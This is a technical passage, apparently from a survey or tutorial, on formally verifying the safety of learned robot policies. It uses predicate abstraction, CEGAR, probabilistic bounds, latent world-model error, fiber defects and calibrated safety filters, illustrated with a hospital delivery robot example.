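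A program searches the abstract model for a path to an unsafe state. If there is none, the policy is safe. If the program finds a path, it tries to replay that path in the concrete model. If the replay reaches an unsafe state, the policy is unsafe. Otherwise the path is spurious, and the program adds a predicate to the abstract model to rule it out, then searches again.

Suppose the hospital wants to verify the policy that takes loads through the store only on wet days. The search of the 8-state model finds the path from "dock, carrying" to "corridor, carrying". The program replays this path from each of the six concrete states at the dock. From the three wet states, the policy sends the robot to the store, which is off the path. From the three dry states, the robot follows the path but ends in a dry corridor, which is safe. The path is therefore spurious.

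To remove it, the program adds the predicate "floor wet", which separates the dry corridor states the robot really reaches from the wet ones that make the fiber unsafe. The new predicate applies in every room, so the number of abstract states doubles to 16. In the new model, the robot goes from the dry dock to the dry corridor and from the wet dock to the store. The second search finds no path to "corridor, carrying, wet", which completes the proof.

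Having 16 states also helps a planner that searches for its own safe route. The planner can use the corridor on dry days, which cuts the average trip from 7 minutes to the 4.3 calculated earlier. The loop never adds the battery level, because no false alarm depends on it.

If the policy always takes the corridor, the first search finds the same abstract path, but the replay from a wet dock ends in a wet corridor. No refinement can remove this path, so the program stops and gives the overseer a specific example of an unsafe trip, which is probably more useful than a general warning.

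The loop always ends for the hospital robot. Each refinement splits at least one abstract state, and there are only 48 concrete states, so the program can refine the 8-state model at most 40 times. A system with continuous quantities such as speed or position has infinitely many concrete states, so the loop may never end.

A proof can also need less detail than a reader does. Suppose the engineers include only the steps that this policy takes, and the policy never drives a load into the wet corridor from any room. Then the two-state map from the first section ("safe" and "unsafe") is enough for the proof, because no step leads from "safe" to "unsafe". An overseer who reads this map learns that the policy is safe, but nothing about the wet floor or what would happen under another policy.

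### Policies stored in neural networks

To build the abstract model for a policy, a program must determine which actions the policy chooses within each fiber. For the hospital robot, the program can run the policy on all six states in the fiber. A fiber defined by ranges of speed and position contains infinitely many states, so the program has to analyze the network's weights instead.

*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) does this with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. For each possible abstract step, the solver checks whether the first fiber contains a state where the network chooses an action that leads to the second fiber. These checks take a lot of computation, so the method first tries relaxed versions with fewer constraints. If a relaxed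 version has no solution, neither does the full one, and the method can leave out the step.

This method, policy predicate abstraction, considers only actions that the network would choose. Ordinary predicate abstraction would include every action the robot is able to take, such as driving a load into a wet corridor, so it would raise alarms about a policy that never does this. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) reports that policy predicate abstraction did better than the ordinary kind in tests on planning problems with added unsafe conditions. It could also outperform checking every state individually and checking only runs up to a fixed length.

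In the 2022 version, people had to choose the predicates. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automated this step with CEGAR. It had to handle a new kind of spurious path, whose steps are all physically possible but include one the network wouldn't choose. The hospital's false alarm was one of these, because the robot could drive from the wet dock into the wet corridor but its policy sends it to the store.

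They compared their tool with an encoding of the same problems for nuXmv, an established verification program. Theirs was the only approach in the experiments that proved any policies safe. This is encouraging, but the tests used planning benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that the method would work for a large robot controller. Later work looks at how to choose predicates to suit a particular policy. Another later paper, *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, looks at actions with random outcomes.

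### Intervals for policies that choose at random

Some policies choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. Suppose the loaded hospital robot takes the corridor with probability 0.99 on dry days and 0.02 on wet days. In the 8-state model, the transition from "dock, carrying" to "corridor, carrying" then has a probability interval of 0.02 to 0.99. Since "corridor, carrying" counts as unsafe, the model guarantees only that the chance of an unsafe trip is at most 99%. With "floor wet" added, the bound is 2% on wet days and 0 on dry days. Over all trips, the risk is 0.1 × 0.02, or one in 500.

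Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to neural networks. For every concrete state s in an abstract state A, they prove that

Pr(failure within k steps from s) ≤ Prᵐᵃˣ(failure within k steps from A).

The right-hand side is the highest probability that the abstract model allows, if an opponent picks the worst values from all the intervals.

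Each fiber is a straight-edged region of the state space. An optimization program finds the lowest and highest score the network can give each action within a region, and the method converts these scores into an interval of probabilities. If the interval for any action is wider than a chosen threshold, the method samples 1,000 states to find a good place to split the region in two. It also calculates where each action can lead from the region, rounding outward to include every possible next state.

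Bacci and Parker tested agents on three simulated tasks: keeping a ball bouncing, avoiding hitting the car in front (cruise control), and balancing a pendulum. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons each. The table shows some of the results. Rectangles limit each variable separately, while octagons also have diagonal edges. For cruise control, the coarse settings allowed wider intervals and reused an earlier region when it contained a new one.

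| Task | Steps covered | Abstraction | Abstract states | Bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Rectangles | 7,796 | 63% | 30 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Octagons | 6,273 | 0% | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Rectangles, coarse | 3,776 | 62% | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons, fine | 16,899 | 3.1% | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | Rectangles | 14,726 | 5.7% | 71 |

The octagon abstraction proves that the ball never stops bouncing within 20 steps, so the 63% bound for the same task came entirely from the choice of abstraction. A high bound is therefore weak evidence that a policy is dangerous, and an overseer who gets one should ask for a finer abstraction or an example of a real failure.

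More flexible shapes didn't always help. For cruise control, Bacci and Parker also tried regions with edges chosen to follow the boundaries between the network's decisions. With the narrower intervals and reuse of earlier regions, these gave a bound of 47%, compared with 7.8% for octagons. Bacci and Parker suspect the regions grew large enough to overlap the unsafe states. Abstractions for fast planning have a similar problem, since grouping states by the planner's choices can merge safe states with unsafe ones.

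The rule for cutting regions has a similar weakness, because it depends on how much the policy's choices vary, not on where the hazards are. If the hospital robot took the corridor with probability 0.99 on both wet and dry days, the interval would have no width, so the method wouldn't separate the two. The bound of 99% would be accurate for wet days, but it would also apply to dry days, when there is no risk, so an overseer couldn't tell which trips to stop.

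Bacci and Parker's 2020 method, MOSAIC, handles policies that always choose the same action in a given state, but whose actions sometimes fail to execute or execute twice. It identifies sets of starting states from which the probability of failure is provably below a chosen limit. An overseer could approve runs that start in those states and look more closely at the rest.

### Predicates chosen from recorded failures

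All these proofs assume that someone has specified which states are unsafe. In *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, Ji and Filieri (2023) instead consider an agent that discovers unsafe states only by entering them. Their method groups the recorded states into boxes, each defined by a range of values for every variable, and looks for the fewest boxes that cover all the recorded unsafe states. The boxes may also cover safe states, up to a chosen share f. This is a version of the set cover problem, which also came up in choosing facts for an explanation.

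Suppose the hospital records the floor's moisture on a scale from 0 to 100 and the weight of each load. Three loads spoiled, at moisture 55 with 3 kg, 60 with 8 kg and 90 with 5 kg. Seven loads arrived intact, six of them at moisture below 40 and one, in a waterproof container, at moisture 75 with 4 kg. A single box spanning moisture 55 to 90 and weight 3 to 8 kg covers all three failures, but it also covers the waterproof load, which is one of the seven safe trips, or 14%. One box is enough if f is 20%, but if f is 10%, the method needs two, such as one for the first two failures and a small one around the third.

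The resulting abstraction has few predicates, chosen to separate safe states from unsafe ones rather than to speed up planning. Boxes like "moisture from 55 to 90, load from 3 to 8 kg" are fairly easy to read. To keep the model small, the method merges neighboring abstract states if they have the same safety label and similar probabilities of leading to safe and unsafe states. This tends to leave more detail near known hazards.

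However, the method treats every state as safe until the agent has evidence that it is unsafe. In the hospital example, a 5 kg load at moisture 50 lies outside both boxes, so it counts as safe even though nobody has tried it. The second soundness condition therefore holds only for unsafe states in the recordings. The first condition holds only approximately, because the method estimates the abstract transitions from how often they occurred.

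Ji and Filieri use the abstraction to improve training. When the abstract model shows too high a risk, their system extracts a small part of it that explains the violation, and the agent practices in a simulation of that part before acting again. In preliminary experiments, this reduced safety violations by an average of 40.3% compared with two standard learning algorithms and 29.1% compared with earlier safety methods, with similar rewards. The method is useful for reducing accidents during learning, but the resulting model does not give an overseer a proof of safety.

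### Checks on each step of an abstraction

Engineers who write an abstract model by hand also need to know whether they have removed too much detail. In *An Incremental Method for Synthesizing Action Theory Abstractions*, Banihashemi, Lespérance and Mancanelli describe how engineers can check each simplification as they make it. Their method uses the situation calculus, a logic that represents each situation by the sequence of actions that led to it. An engineer defines each abstract action as a short program of concrete actions and each abstract fact as a formula about concrete facts.

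"Sound" has a stricter meaning here than in the proofs above. An abstract theory is sound if, for every world the concrete theory allows, it allows a matching world in which the same abstract facts hold and the same abstract actions are possible at every step. If a sound theory implies that a plan works, at least one detailed way of carrying out the plan achieves the same result. The theory is also complete if every world it allows has a match among the worlds the concrete theory allows. When the abstract theory fully specifies the starting situation and the concrete theory is consistent, soundness implies completeness.

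In the paper's travel-booking example, the engineer first defines a single action, "book hotel room", that combines selecting a room, applying any reward plan and paying. The method works backward through the program to calculate when the new action is possible and what it changes. Banihashemi and colleagues prove that adding actions this way, or adding facts defined from old ones, always gives a sound and complete abstraction. They assume that the programs have no loops and no random or free choices. Problems arise when the engineer drops facts.

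For example, the engineer might replace a customer's points balance with a single fact, "has a reward benefit", which is true if the customer has a reward plan and at least 100 points. This works as long as bookings only add points, but it fails if customers can also redeem 100 points. A customer with 100 points and one with 200 look the same in the abstract theory, but after redeeming, only the second still has the benefit. The method rejects the step and reports why it failed, so the engineer can add a fact that distinguishes the two cases.

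This check could protect the hospital from some mistakes. Suppose the concrete model includes the earlier fact "load exposed", which records that a load has been in the wet corridor. An engineer combines the two drives from dock to ward into one action, "deliver by corridor", and then tries to remove "floor wet". The method would reject this because two situations that look the same without "floor wet" could lead to different values of "load exposed".

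If the engineer drops "load exposed" as well, the step passes. The remaining facts about rooms and loads are predictable without the floor, so the abstract theory is sound and complete in the sense of the situation calculus. However, it hides the hazard, and the combined action hides the moment when the robot is in the corridor. The guarantee covers only the facts that the engineer keeps, and only before and after each abstract action. For oversight, it therefore makes sense to prohibit engineers from dropping any fact that records harm.

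If each step is sound, the whole sequence is too, so engineers can simplify a large model gradually. So far the method is only theoretical. Banihashemi and colleagues plan software that would run the checks with an SMT solver, and they leave loops and nondeterministic programs for future work. They also suggest that language models could propose abstractions for such software to check.

### Requirements and current limits

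A safety proof requires a concrete model of how the environment responds to each action. Mazouni and colleagues say that policy predicate abstraction also requires access to the network's weights. They describe statistical model checking as an alternative. It treats the network as a black box and simulates many runs, but it gives an estimate with a margin of error and still needs a formal model of the task.

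The proof also covers only what the model includes. Bacci and Parker's 2022 method assumes that the policy sees the true state, so it could cover the hospital robot with a perfect floor sensor, but not the version with a camera classifier that is wrong 5% of the time. If the engineers added these errors to the model, the bound for a wet day would be at least 5%, because the robot takes its load through the corridor on 5% of wet days.

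The second requirement is a formal unsafe condition, which people have to supply. Writing it down can reveal a gap in the model. If the model doesn't include whether the floor is wet, the engineers can't define "loaded in the wet corridor", so they would discover the missing fact before starting the proof.

Computing time is often the tightest limit. The step counts in the table above are typically the most that Bacci and Parker could check within three hours, and the bounds don't apply to later steps. The pendulum network has roughly 4,500 weights, while LeWorldModel, described earlier, has about 15 million parameters. More generally, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that the complexity that makes learned robots capable also makes it hard to establish confidence in them.

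Engineers can save time by checking one decision at a time, which *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) calls step-wise verification. For the hospital robot, the property might be "at the dock with a load and a wet floor, never choose the corridor". A program can check this from the network alone, without a model of the building, but someone must already know that the corridor is dangerous in that situation.

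Even a single decision can be hard to verify. Exact methods translate the network into logical constraints, and in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the network's size. In the networks for the pendulum, each of the 128 hidden neurons is either active or inactive, which gives up to 2¹²⁸ combinations. Solvers can usually rule out most of them without checking each one. Faster methods calculate a range of possible values for each layer in turn, but the ranges are wider than necessary, so these methods can raise false alarms.

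When a proof takes too long, engineers can use falsification, which searches for a run that violates the condition. Manganaris and colleagues point out that falsification is good at finding faults but can't guarantee that there are none. A search that finds no violation is still some evidence of safety, especially if it included rare situations such as wet floors.

An abstraction that is proved to preserve safety may still be too complicated for the overseer to read. The cruise-control abstraction with the best bound has 16,899 abstract states, each a region with up to eight sides for every pair of variables. The hospital's 16-state model is readable because nurses already use the predicate that removed the false alarm. An automatic method might instead choose a complicated inequality. The earlier compromise of one model for software and another for the overseer therefore makes sense here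 too. If the overseer will use the second model to judge whether a plan is safe, that model needs its own check against the two soundness conditions.

If the concrete model is a learned network, the proof shows only that the planner is safe under that network's predictions. A guarantee about the real hospital would also need a limit on the network's prediction error.

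## Carrying a safety guarantee from a lossy encoder to the real system

Engineers can estimate a learned model's prediction error by comparing its predictions with what the robot does. But this estimate isn't enough for a safety guarantee if the encoder maps a safe state and an unsafe state to the same latent.

### The error of a learned discrete model

In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) start with a neural network policy for an environment whose rules nobody has written down. They train an encoder that turns each state into a short string of bits, a model of how these strings change, and a copy of the policy that reads only the strings. The strings and the model form a finite MDP, so a model checker can calculate how likely the copied policy is to fail in it. The guarantees cover only the copy, so the real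 system has to run the copy instead of the original policy.

Two averages measure how well the model fits, both taken over the states and actions that occur when the robot follows the copied policy. The reward loss is the average difference between the real and predicted rewards. The transition loss L is the average total variation distance between the real and predicted distributions of the next latent. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

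Suppose a learned model of the hospital robot keeps the room, the load and a label that marks a loaded robot in the wet corridor as unsafe. At the dock, wet and dry days share a latent, so the model predicts an unsafe corridor with probability 0.1. The real probability is 0 on dry days and 1 on wet days, so the prediction is off by 0.1 on dry days and 0.9 on wet days. Since 90% of days are dry, the average distance for this step is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The transition loss can therefore reveal a fiber that is contaminated with respect to an action, if the model includes a label for the harm.

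To estimate the loss, engineers record a run and average 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the latent that came next. About 33,400 steps are enough to bring this average within 0.01 of its true value with 99.5% confidence. However, the average can overstate the loss, because real chance raises it just as missing facts do. If the floor really became wet at random whenever the robot entered the corridor, the model would be exactly right, but the average for this step would still be 0.18.

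The bound for safety concerns the discounted probability of failure, in which a failure t steps ahead counts as γᵗ, for a discount factor γ below 1. Let F be its real value after a given state and action, and F̄ the value in the learned model. Delgrange and colleagues prove that

average |F − F̄| ≤ γL / (1 − γ).

The reward loss appears only in a similar bound for total reward.

Both results assume that the encoder preserves safety labels, so a safe state and an unsafe state never map to the same latent state. Delgrange and colleagues ensure this by reserving some bits of the latent state and copying the labels into them. This meets the second soundness condition from the last section, as long as the labels are reliable while the robot runs.

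### What an average can hide

Suppose the hospital robot always takes the corridor, and each round trip takes four drives. If the model predicts the other three drives perfectly, the transition loss is 0.18 / 4 = 0.045. With γ = 0.9, the average error in the failure value is at most 0.405. A direct calculation that treats the trips as one endless sequence gives a real average error of 0.03. But for a loaded robot at the dock on a wet day, the error is 0.68, because failure is one step away and the model gives it a low probability.

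Delgrange and colleagues also bound the difference in failure value between two states that share a latent. They multiply the bound above by 1/ξ₁ + 1/ξ₂, where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the fractions of time the robot spends in the two states. In the hospital, the loaded robot is at the dock for 2.5% of its steps on wet days and 22.5% on dry days. The multiplier is therefore about 44 and the bound is 18, which is uninformative because failure values never exceed 1. The guarantee is weakest for states the robot rarely visits, which may well include the dangerous ones.

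Even the average bound can be too large to use. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) improved the training method in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* and calculated failure values for five standard control tasks with γ = 0.99. The last column of the table below gives the bound calculated from their estimated losses.

| Task | Latent states | Transition loss | Failure value in the model | Bound on average error |
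|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.40 | 0.032 | 40 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.38 | 0 | 38 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 0.002 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 0.070 | 13 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 0.035 | 53 |

The bound would have to be well below 1 to be informative about failure. At this discount factor, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires a transition loss of about 0.001, over a hundred times smaller than the best one in the table. The models are probably much better than the bounds suggest. In LunarLander, for example, the total reward the model predicted from the start differed from the measured average by only 0.04. But this compares only reward from one starting point and doesn't guarantee anything about failures.

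The averages also become outdated when the policy changes. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that trained mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a faster shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has rarely been there and has never encountered the forklifts that use it. Delgrange proposes updating the error estimates as the robot collects data and marking such routes as uncertified until it has enough. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't test this proposal.

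### Worst-case model error

A bound on the largest error avoids the problem of rare states. In *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) compute the next latent in two ways, by letting the real system take a step and encoding the result, and by encoding the current state and letting the latent model take the step. The forward-conjugacy error, ε, is the largest distance between the two results anywhere in a chosen region. In continuous time, ε is instead the largest difference between the latent's velocities under the two methods.

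A small ε approximately satisfies the first soundness condition, that every concrete step has an abstract counterpart. For the second condition, Lutkus and colleagues define the safe latents as those that no unsafe state maps to. If a controller provably keeps the latent inside this set despite the model error, the real system stays safe.

But if every latent corresponds to at least one unsafe state, the set of safe latents is empty and the theorem gives no guarantee, no matter how accurate the latent model is. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) studies when this makes a guarantee impossible and when engineers can still get a weaker one. It gives a theoretical account of failures like the one Kim and colleagues observed when a robot with a color camera left its wax on the hot plate.

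### A failure that no latent monitor can detect

The main example in Mootz and colleagues has two state variables, x₁ and x₂. The encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂. They change according to

dx₁/dt = u + c·x₂

dx₂/dt = b·x₁ − a·x₂,

where u is the controller's action and a, b and c are constants. Take c = 0, so x₂ has no effect on x₁, and a = −1, so x₂ grows in proportion to itself. The controller does nothing (u = 0), and x₁ starts at 0 and stays there.

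Let safety be h = 1 − x₁ − x₂, where negative values are unsafe. For example, x₁ could be the position of a parked hospital robot and x₂ how far its load is leaning, where the load falls when x₂ reaches 1. If x₂ starts at 0.01, it equals 0.01eᵗ after t seconds and reaches 1 after about 4.6 seconds.

| Seconds | Latent | Action | x₂ | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
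| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.48 | −0.48 |

The latent model's prediction, dx₁/dt = u, is exact, so ε = 0. A filter that measures safety by 1 − x₁ gets a value of 1 throughout.

No monitor of latents and actions can detect this failure, because a safe run can produce the same latents and actions at every moment. If x₂ starts at exactly 0, it stays at 0 and the system is safe forever, but the monitor receives the same inputs as in the unsafe run. Its stored history is also the same, so it must give the same output in both runs. It therefore either raises a false alarm in the safe run or misses the failure in the unsafe one. A monitor that used random numbers would raise alarms equally often in both.

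The proof doesn't depend on the monitor's design, so a larger network or a longer memory wouldn't help. Checking the latent model's predictions against the latents that follow wouldn't help either, since the predictions are perfect. But the proof doesn't cover a monitor that observes the world without going through the encoder. A sensor that measured how far the load was leaning would detect the problem in time, and so might a program that read the camera images before the encoder compressed them.

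### Three conditions that rule out a certificate

Mootz and colleagues define a certificate as a function B of the latent that never overstates safety. If z is the latent for state x, then B(z) ≤ h(x) must hold for every state the system can reach. In the example, B(0) would have to be at most 1 − 0.01eᵗ for every t, and no finite number is that low. This impossibility comes from three conditions together:

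1. The latents never reveal the dropped variable, even over time.
2. The dropped variable is unstable.
3. Safety has no lowest value among the reachable states that share a latent.

If c is 0.1 instead of 0, the leaning load slightly moves the robot, and the first condition fails. Engineers can then calculate x₂ as (dx₁/dt − u)/c from how the latent changes. Dividing by c amplifies noise, so an error of 0.01 in the measured speed becomes an error of 0.1 in x₂, which is ten times its starting value. Mootz and colleagues leave open how well this reconstruction would work as c approaches 0.

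If a is 1 instead of −1, the second condition fails because the load straightens up by itself. With x₁ at 0, x₂ never exceeds its starting value of 0.01, so B(0) = 0.99 is a valid certificate. The encoder still hides x₂, but this weakens the guarantee by only 0.01.

The third condition fails if harm levels off. Mootz and colleagues replace x₂ in the safety function with a multiple of tanh(x₂), which never exceeds 1. With h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5·tanh(x₂), h can't fall below 0.5 at x₁ = 0, so B(0) = 0.5 is a certificate even though x₂ is hidden and grows without limit. A time limit has a similar effect. In the original example, B(0) = 0.45 is valid if every run ends after 4 seconds and x₂ starts no higher than 0.01.

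A certificate can exist without being useful. A real load can't lean any further once it is on the floor, so its safety has a minimum, perhaps −1. B(0) = −1 is then a valid certificate, but it can never confirm that the robot is safe.

For linear systems, engineers can check whether the encoder hides an unstable direction that affects safety. They find the growing directions that never show up in the latents and test whether the safety function changes along any of them. If it does, no continuous certificate exists. Otherwise, the encoder requires only a finite margin. The proof assumes that the visible part of the state stays bounded and that every hidden direction either grows or shrinks. It also excludes systems that become safer without limit in every run. This test is less strict than the condition for stabilization proved by Toso and colleagues, because an encoder may hide a growing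 direction that doesn't affect safety. The test needs only the system's equations, the encoder and the safety function, so engineers can run it before training a policy.

### The fiber defect and the transfer bound

When a certificate is possible, its value depends on how much safety varies within a fiber. Mootz and colleagues choose one reachable reference state in each fiber, written x_z for the fiber of latent z. The fiber defect is

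D(z) = sup [h(x_z) − h(x)],

where x runs over the reachable states in the fiber. The defect is the most that safety can fall below its reference value while the latent stays the same. States safer than the reference don't increase it, and it is 0 if the whole fiber is equally safe.

In the hospital example, suppose safety is −1 for a loaded robot in the wet corridor and 1 everywhere else. In the 8-state model, the fiber of "corridor, carrying" has a defect of 2 if the reference state is dry and 0 if it is wet, but the wet state's safety value is itself −1. The overseer can therefore count on a safety of only −1 with either reference state. In the 16-state model, every defect is 0.

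The transfer bound combines the fiber defect with the model error. It applies to a barrier B, a function of the latent that the controller keeps from falling too fast. In the latent model, B may decrease at a rate of at most αB, for a constant α chosen by the engineers. B must also be no higher than the true safety of each reference state. For any run that starts with B at or above −Gε/α, the theorem states that

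h(x) ≥ B(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Gε/α + D*).

G is the steepest slope of B over the reachable latents, ε is the worst-case model error, and D* is the largest fiber defect.

The term Gε/α is the margin for model error. The real latent's velocity can differ from the prediction by up to ε per second, so B can fall up to Gε per second faster than predicted. At B = −Gε/α, the controller's rule requires B to rise at a rate of at least Gε in the latent model. This is just enough to cancel the error, so B can't fall any lower. A larger α reduces this margin. The fiber defect is the second margin, and it doesn't depend on α or the latent model's accuracy.

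Suppose the margin for model error is 0.1 and the largest defect is 0.4. The bound guarantees only that safety stays above −0.5, which still allows unsafe states. To guarantee safety, the engineers must set the controller's limit at B = 0.5 instead of 0. Model error can then lower B to 0.4, and variation within the fiber can lower safety by another 0.4, to 0. The engineers must also check that the controller can enforce the stricter limit. If B never exceeds 0.5, there is no room for these margins and the guarantee is useless.

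In a second version of the two-variable example, x₁ stays at 0.5 and x₂ starts between −0.5 and 0.8. Safety is 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂, b is 1, and the latent model is again exact. The barrier 1 − x₁ equals 0.5 in every row of the table below, and the reference state has x₂ = 0.

| a | Upper limit of x₂ | Fiber defect | Guaranteed safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
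| 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 2.5 | −2.0 |
| 0 or less | None | Infinite | None |

As a falls, x₂ settles more slowly and at a higher level. When a is below 0.5, the system can become unsafe even though the latent, the barrier and the model error stay the same.

Engineers can also bound the defect without examining every fiber. If the hidden variables start within a distance V of 0, shrink at a rate of at least a and receive a push of at most κ, they stay within V + κ/a of 0. Two states in a fiber are therefore at most 2(V + κ/a) apart, and multiplying this distance by the steepest rate of change in safety along the fiber gives a bound on the defect. For the first row of the table, the bound is 1.425, more than three times the true defect of 0.4. The bound is easier to compute than the defect, but it could lead engineers to reject a usable encoder.

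### The cartpole test

Mootz and colleagues then tested these ideas on a simulated cart that balances a pole as it moves along a 4-meter track. Safety is 1 − |p|/2, where p is the cart's position in meters from the center, so safety is 0 at either end.

The first encoder was written by hand and keeps only the pole's angle and its rate of change. Without friction, the cart's position has no effect on the pole, so the encoder discards nothing needed to predict its own latents. In two runs, the pole started at the same angle, but one cart started at rest in the center and the other started 1.5 meters to one side, moving at 0.5 meters per second. The latents were identical throughout, yet the carts left opposite ends of the track, after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds.

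The main test used learned encoders that compressed the four physical state variables into two numbers. Thirty plain encoders learned to predict their own latents and to support a controller that imitated an expert. Another thirty had the same training plus a safety readout, an extra loss that trained them to make the cart's position easy to calculate from the latent. The two groups imitated the expert equally well. The comparison excludes one plain encoder because it let the cart leave the track.

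They called a bound useful if the barrier's highest value exceeded the sum of the two estimated margins. The table shows the results for α = 4.

| Measure | Plain encoders | With safety readout |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in reading the cart's position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Average latent-model error | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Average margin for model error | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Median fiber defect | 0.80 | 0.03 |
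| Encoders with a useful bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

Choosing encoders by latent-model error would, if anything, have favored the plain ones. The two groups' errors overlapped widely, and the difference between their averages could be due to chance, but their fiber defects didn't overlap at all. For a typical plain encoder, the defect alone took up most of the barrier's range, which can't exceed 1. In some pairs of recorded states with nearly the same latent, one cart was near the center and the other was about 1.5 meters away.

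Model error still mattered for the encoders with a safety readout. At α = 1, which makes the margin for model error four times as large, only 3 of the 30 had a useful bound. No plain encoder had one at any of the four values of α tested.

The comparison favored the fiber defect because the safety readout trained encoders to preserve the cart's position, which is all that safety depends on. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the defect would rank encoders that differ in other ways. All 59 remaining encoders kept the cart on the track, so safe behavior isn't the same as a useful bound. With the excluded encoder, the cart reached the end of the track while the barrier value was still 0.26.

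None of these bounds is a proof, because Mootz and colleagues estimated the model error and the defect from samples, and the estimated defect can be too high or too low. They present the test as a diagnostic that engineers can run while designing an encoder. The test also required the true physical states, which a robot that learns from camera images doesn't have. The theory assumes a smooth encoder that reads only the current state, so it doesn't yet cover encoders with memory or discrete latents.

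## Testing on labeled data whether safe and unsafe states are merged

Engineers who don't have the true physical states usually have only a log of latents and actions, with a label for whether each action turned out to be safe. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) shows how to use such a log to measure how badly an encoder mixes safe and unsafe situations.

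### Counting safe transitions in contaminated cells

Each entry in the log is a transition, consisting of a latent, the action the robot took and the outcome. A transition with an unsafe outcome is a hazard. Latents and actions are lists of decimals, so in practice no two entries match exactly, and searching for a safe transition and a hazard with the same latent and action finds nothing. Mootz and colleagues therefore sort similar latents and similar actions into groups called cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains at least one hazard.

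A simple version for the hospital robot counts states instead of transitions and uses the fibers as cells. In the 8-state model, 3 of the 45 safe states share the fiber "corridor, carrying" with unsafe states, so the overlap is 6.7%. In the 16-state model, which includes the floor, the overlap is 0.

Counting transitions reveals the problem at the dock that counting states misses. All six states in "dock, carrying" are safe, but driving from them into the corridor may not be. Suppose the log covers 100 round trips through the corridor, with four drives each, and the floor is wet on ten of the trips. The ten loaded drives into the wet corridor are hazards, and the other 390 drives are safe. Ninety of the safe drives are loaded drives into the dry corridor, which share a cell with the hazards, so the overlap is 90/390, or 23%.

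The overlap is also the price of safety for any filter that makes one decision per cell. Suppose cell j contains aⱼ safe transitions and bⱼ hazards. To accept no recorded hazard, the filter has to refuse every cell in which bⱼ is at least 1, along with all the safe transitions in it. It therefore refuses at least this share of the safe transitions:

(sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells).

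This is the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly these cells accepts no recorded hazard, and no filter of this kind can do that while refusing fewer safe transitions. In the hospital's log, the filter would refuse all 100 loaded drives into the corridor to prevent the ten hazardous ones.

The fiber defect can't rank encoders on data like these. With only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", it reaches its maximum as soon as one fiber contains both safe and unsafe states, whereas the overlap measures how much of the safe data lies in such fibers.

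### Pairs of scenes that differ in one hazard

A high overlap doesn't show which fact the encoder has dropped. To find out, engineers can build pairs of scenes that differ in only one fact, chosen so that the same action is safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. If both scenes produce the same latent, a filter that reads only the latent can't treat them differently.

The hospital could run the same loaded trip in its simulator twice, once with a dry floor and once with a wet one. The 8-state model gives both runs the same abstract state at the dock, and the 16-state model separates them. Two runs that differ only in battery level wouldn't be a useful test, because the trip is equally safe in both.

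Mootz and colleagues built 600 such pairs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball toward a goal. In each pair, the ball's position and speed and the planned action are the same, but a block is in a different place, so the ball hits something in only one of the two scenes. The encoders receive camera images and the ball's position and velocity, but only the images show the block.

Paired scenes separate the effect of one hazard from everything else that varies in a log. But someone has to think of the hazard first and then change it without changing anything else, which is easy in a simulator but harder in a real corridor.

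### Setting a filter's threshold

A practical filter replaces the cells with a trained classifier that gives each proposed action a risk score. The filter refuses any action whose score reaches a threshold. Conformal calibration sets this threshold so that the filter accepts at most a share δ of hazards.

The engineers keep n recorded hazards out of training and score them. They then round δ(n + 1) down to a whole number k and use the kth lowest score as the threshold. If a new hazard comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. The filter accepts the new hazard only if its score ranks among the lowest k, which has probability at most k/(n + 1), and this is no more than δ.

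For the maze, n was 598 and δ was 2%, which gives k = 11 and a probability of at most 11/599, or 1.8%. A limit of 2% requires at least 49 recorded hazards. Kim and colleagues used the same method to set the spill thresholds for their rice-pouring robot.

The guarantee holds for any classifier, even a useless one. But a poor classifier gives some hazards low scores, which lowers the threshold and makes the filter refuse more safe actions. Engineers comparing encoders at the same δ should therefore check how many safe actions the filter refuses with each one.

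### Three designs compared

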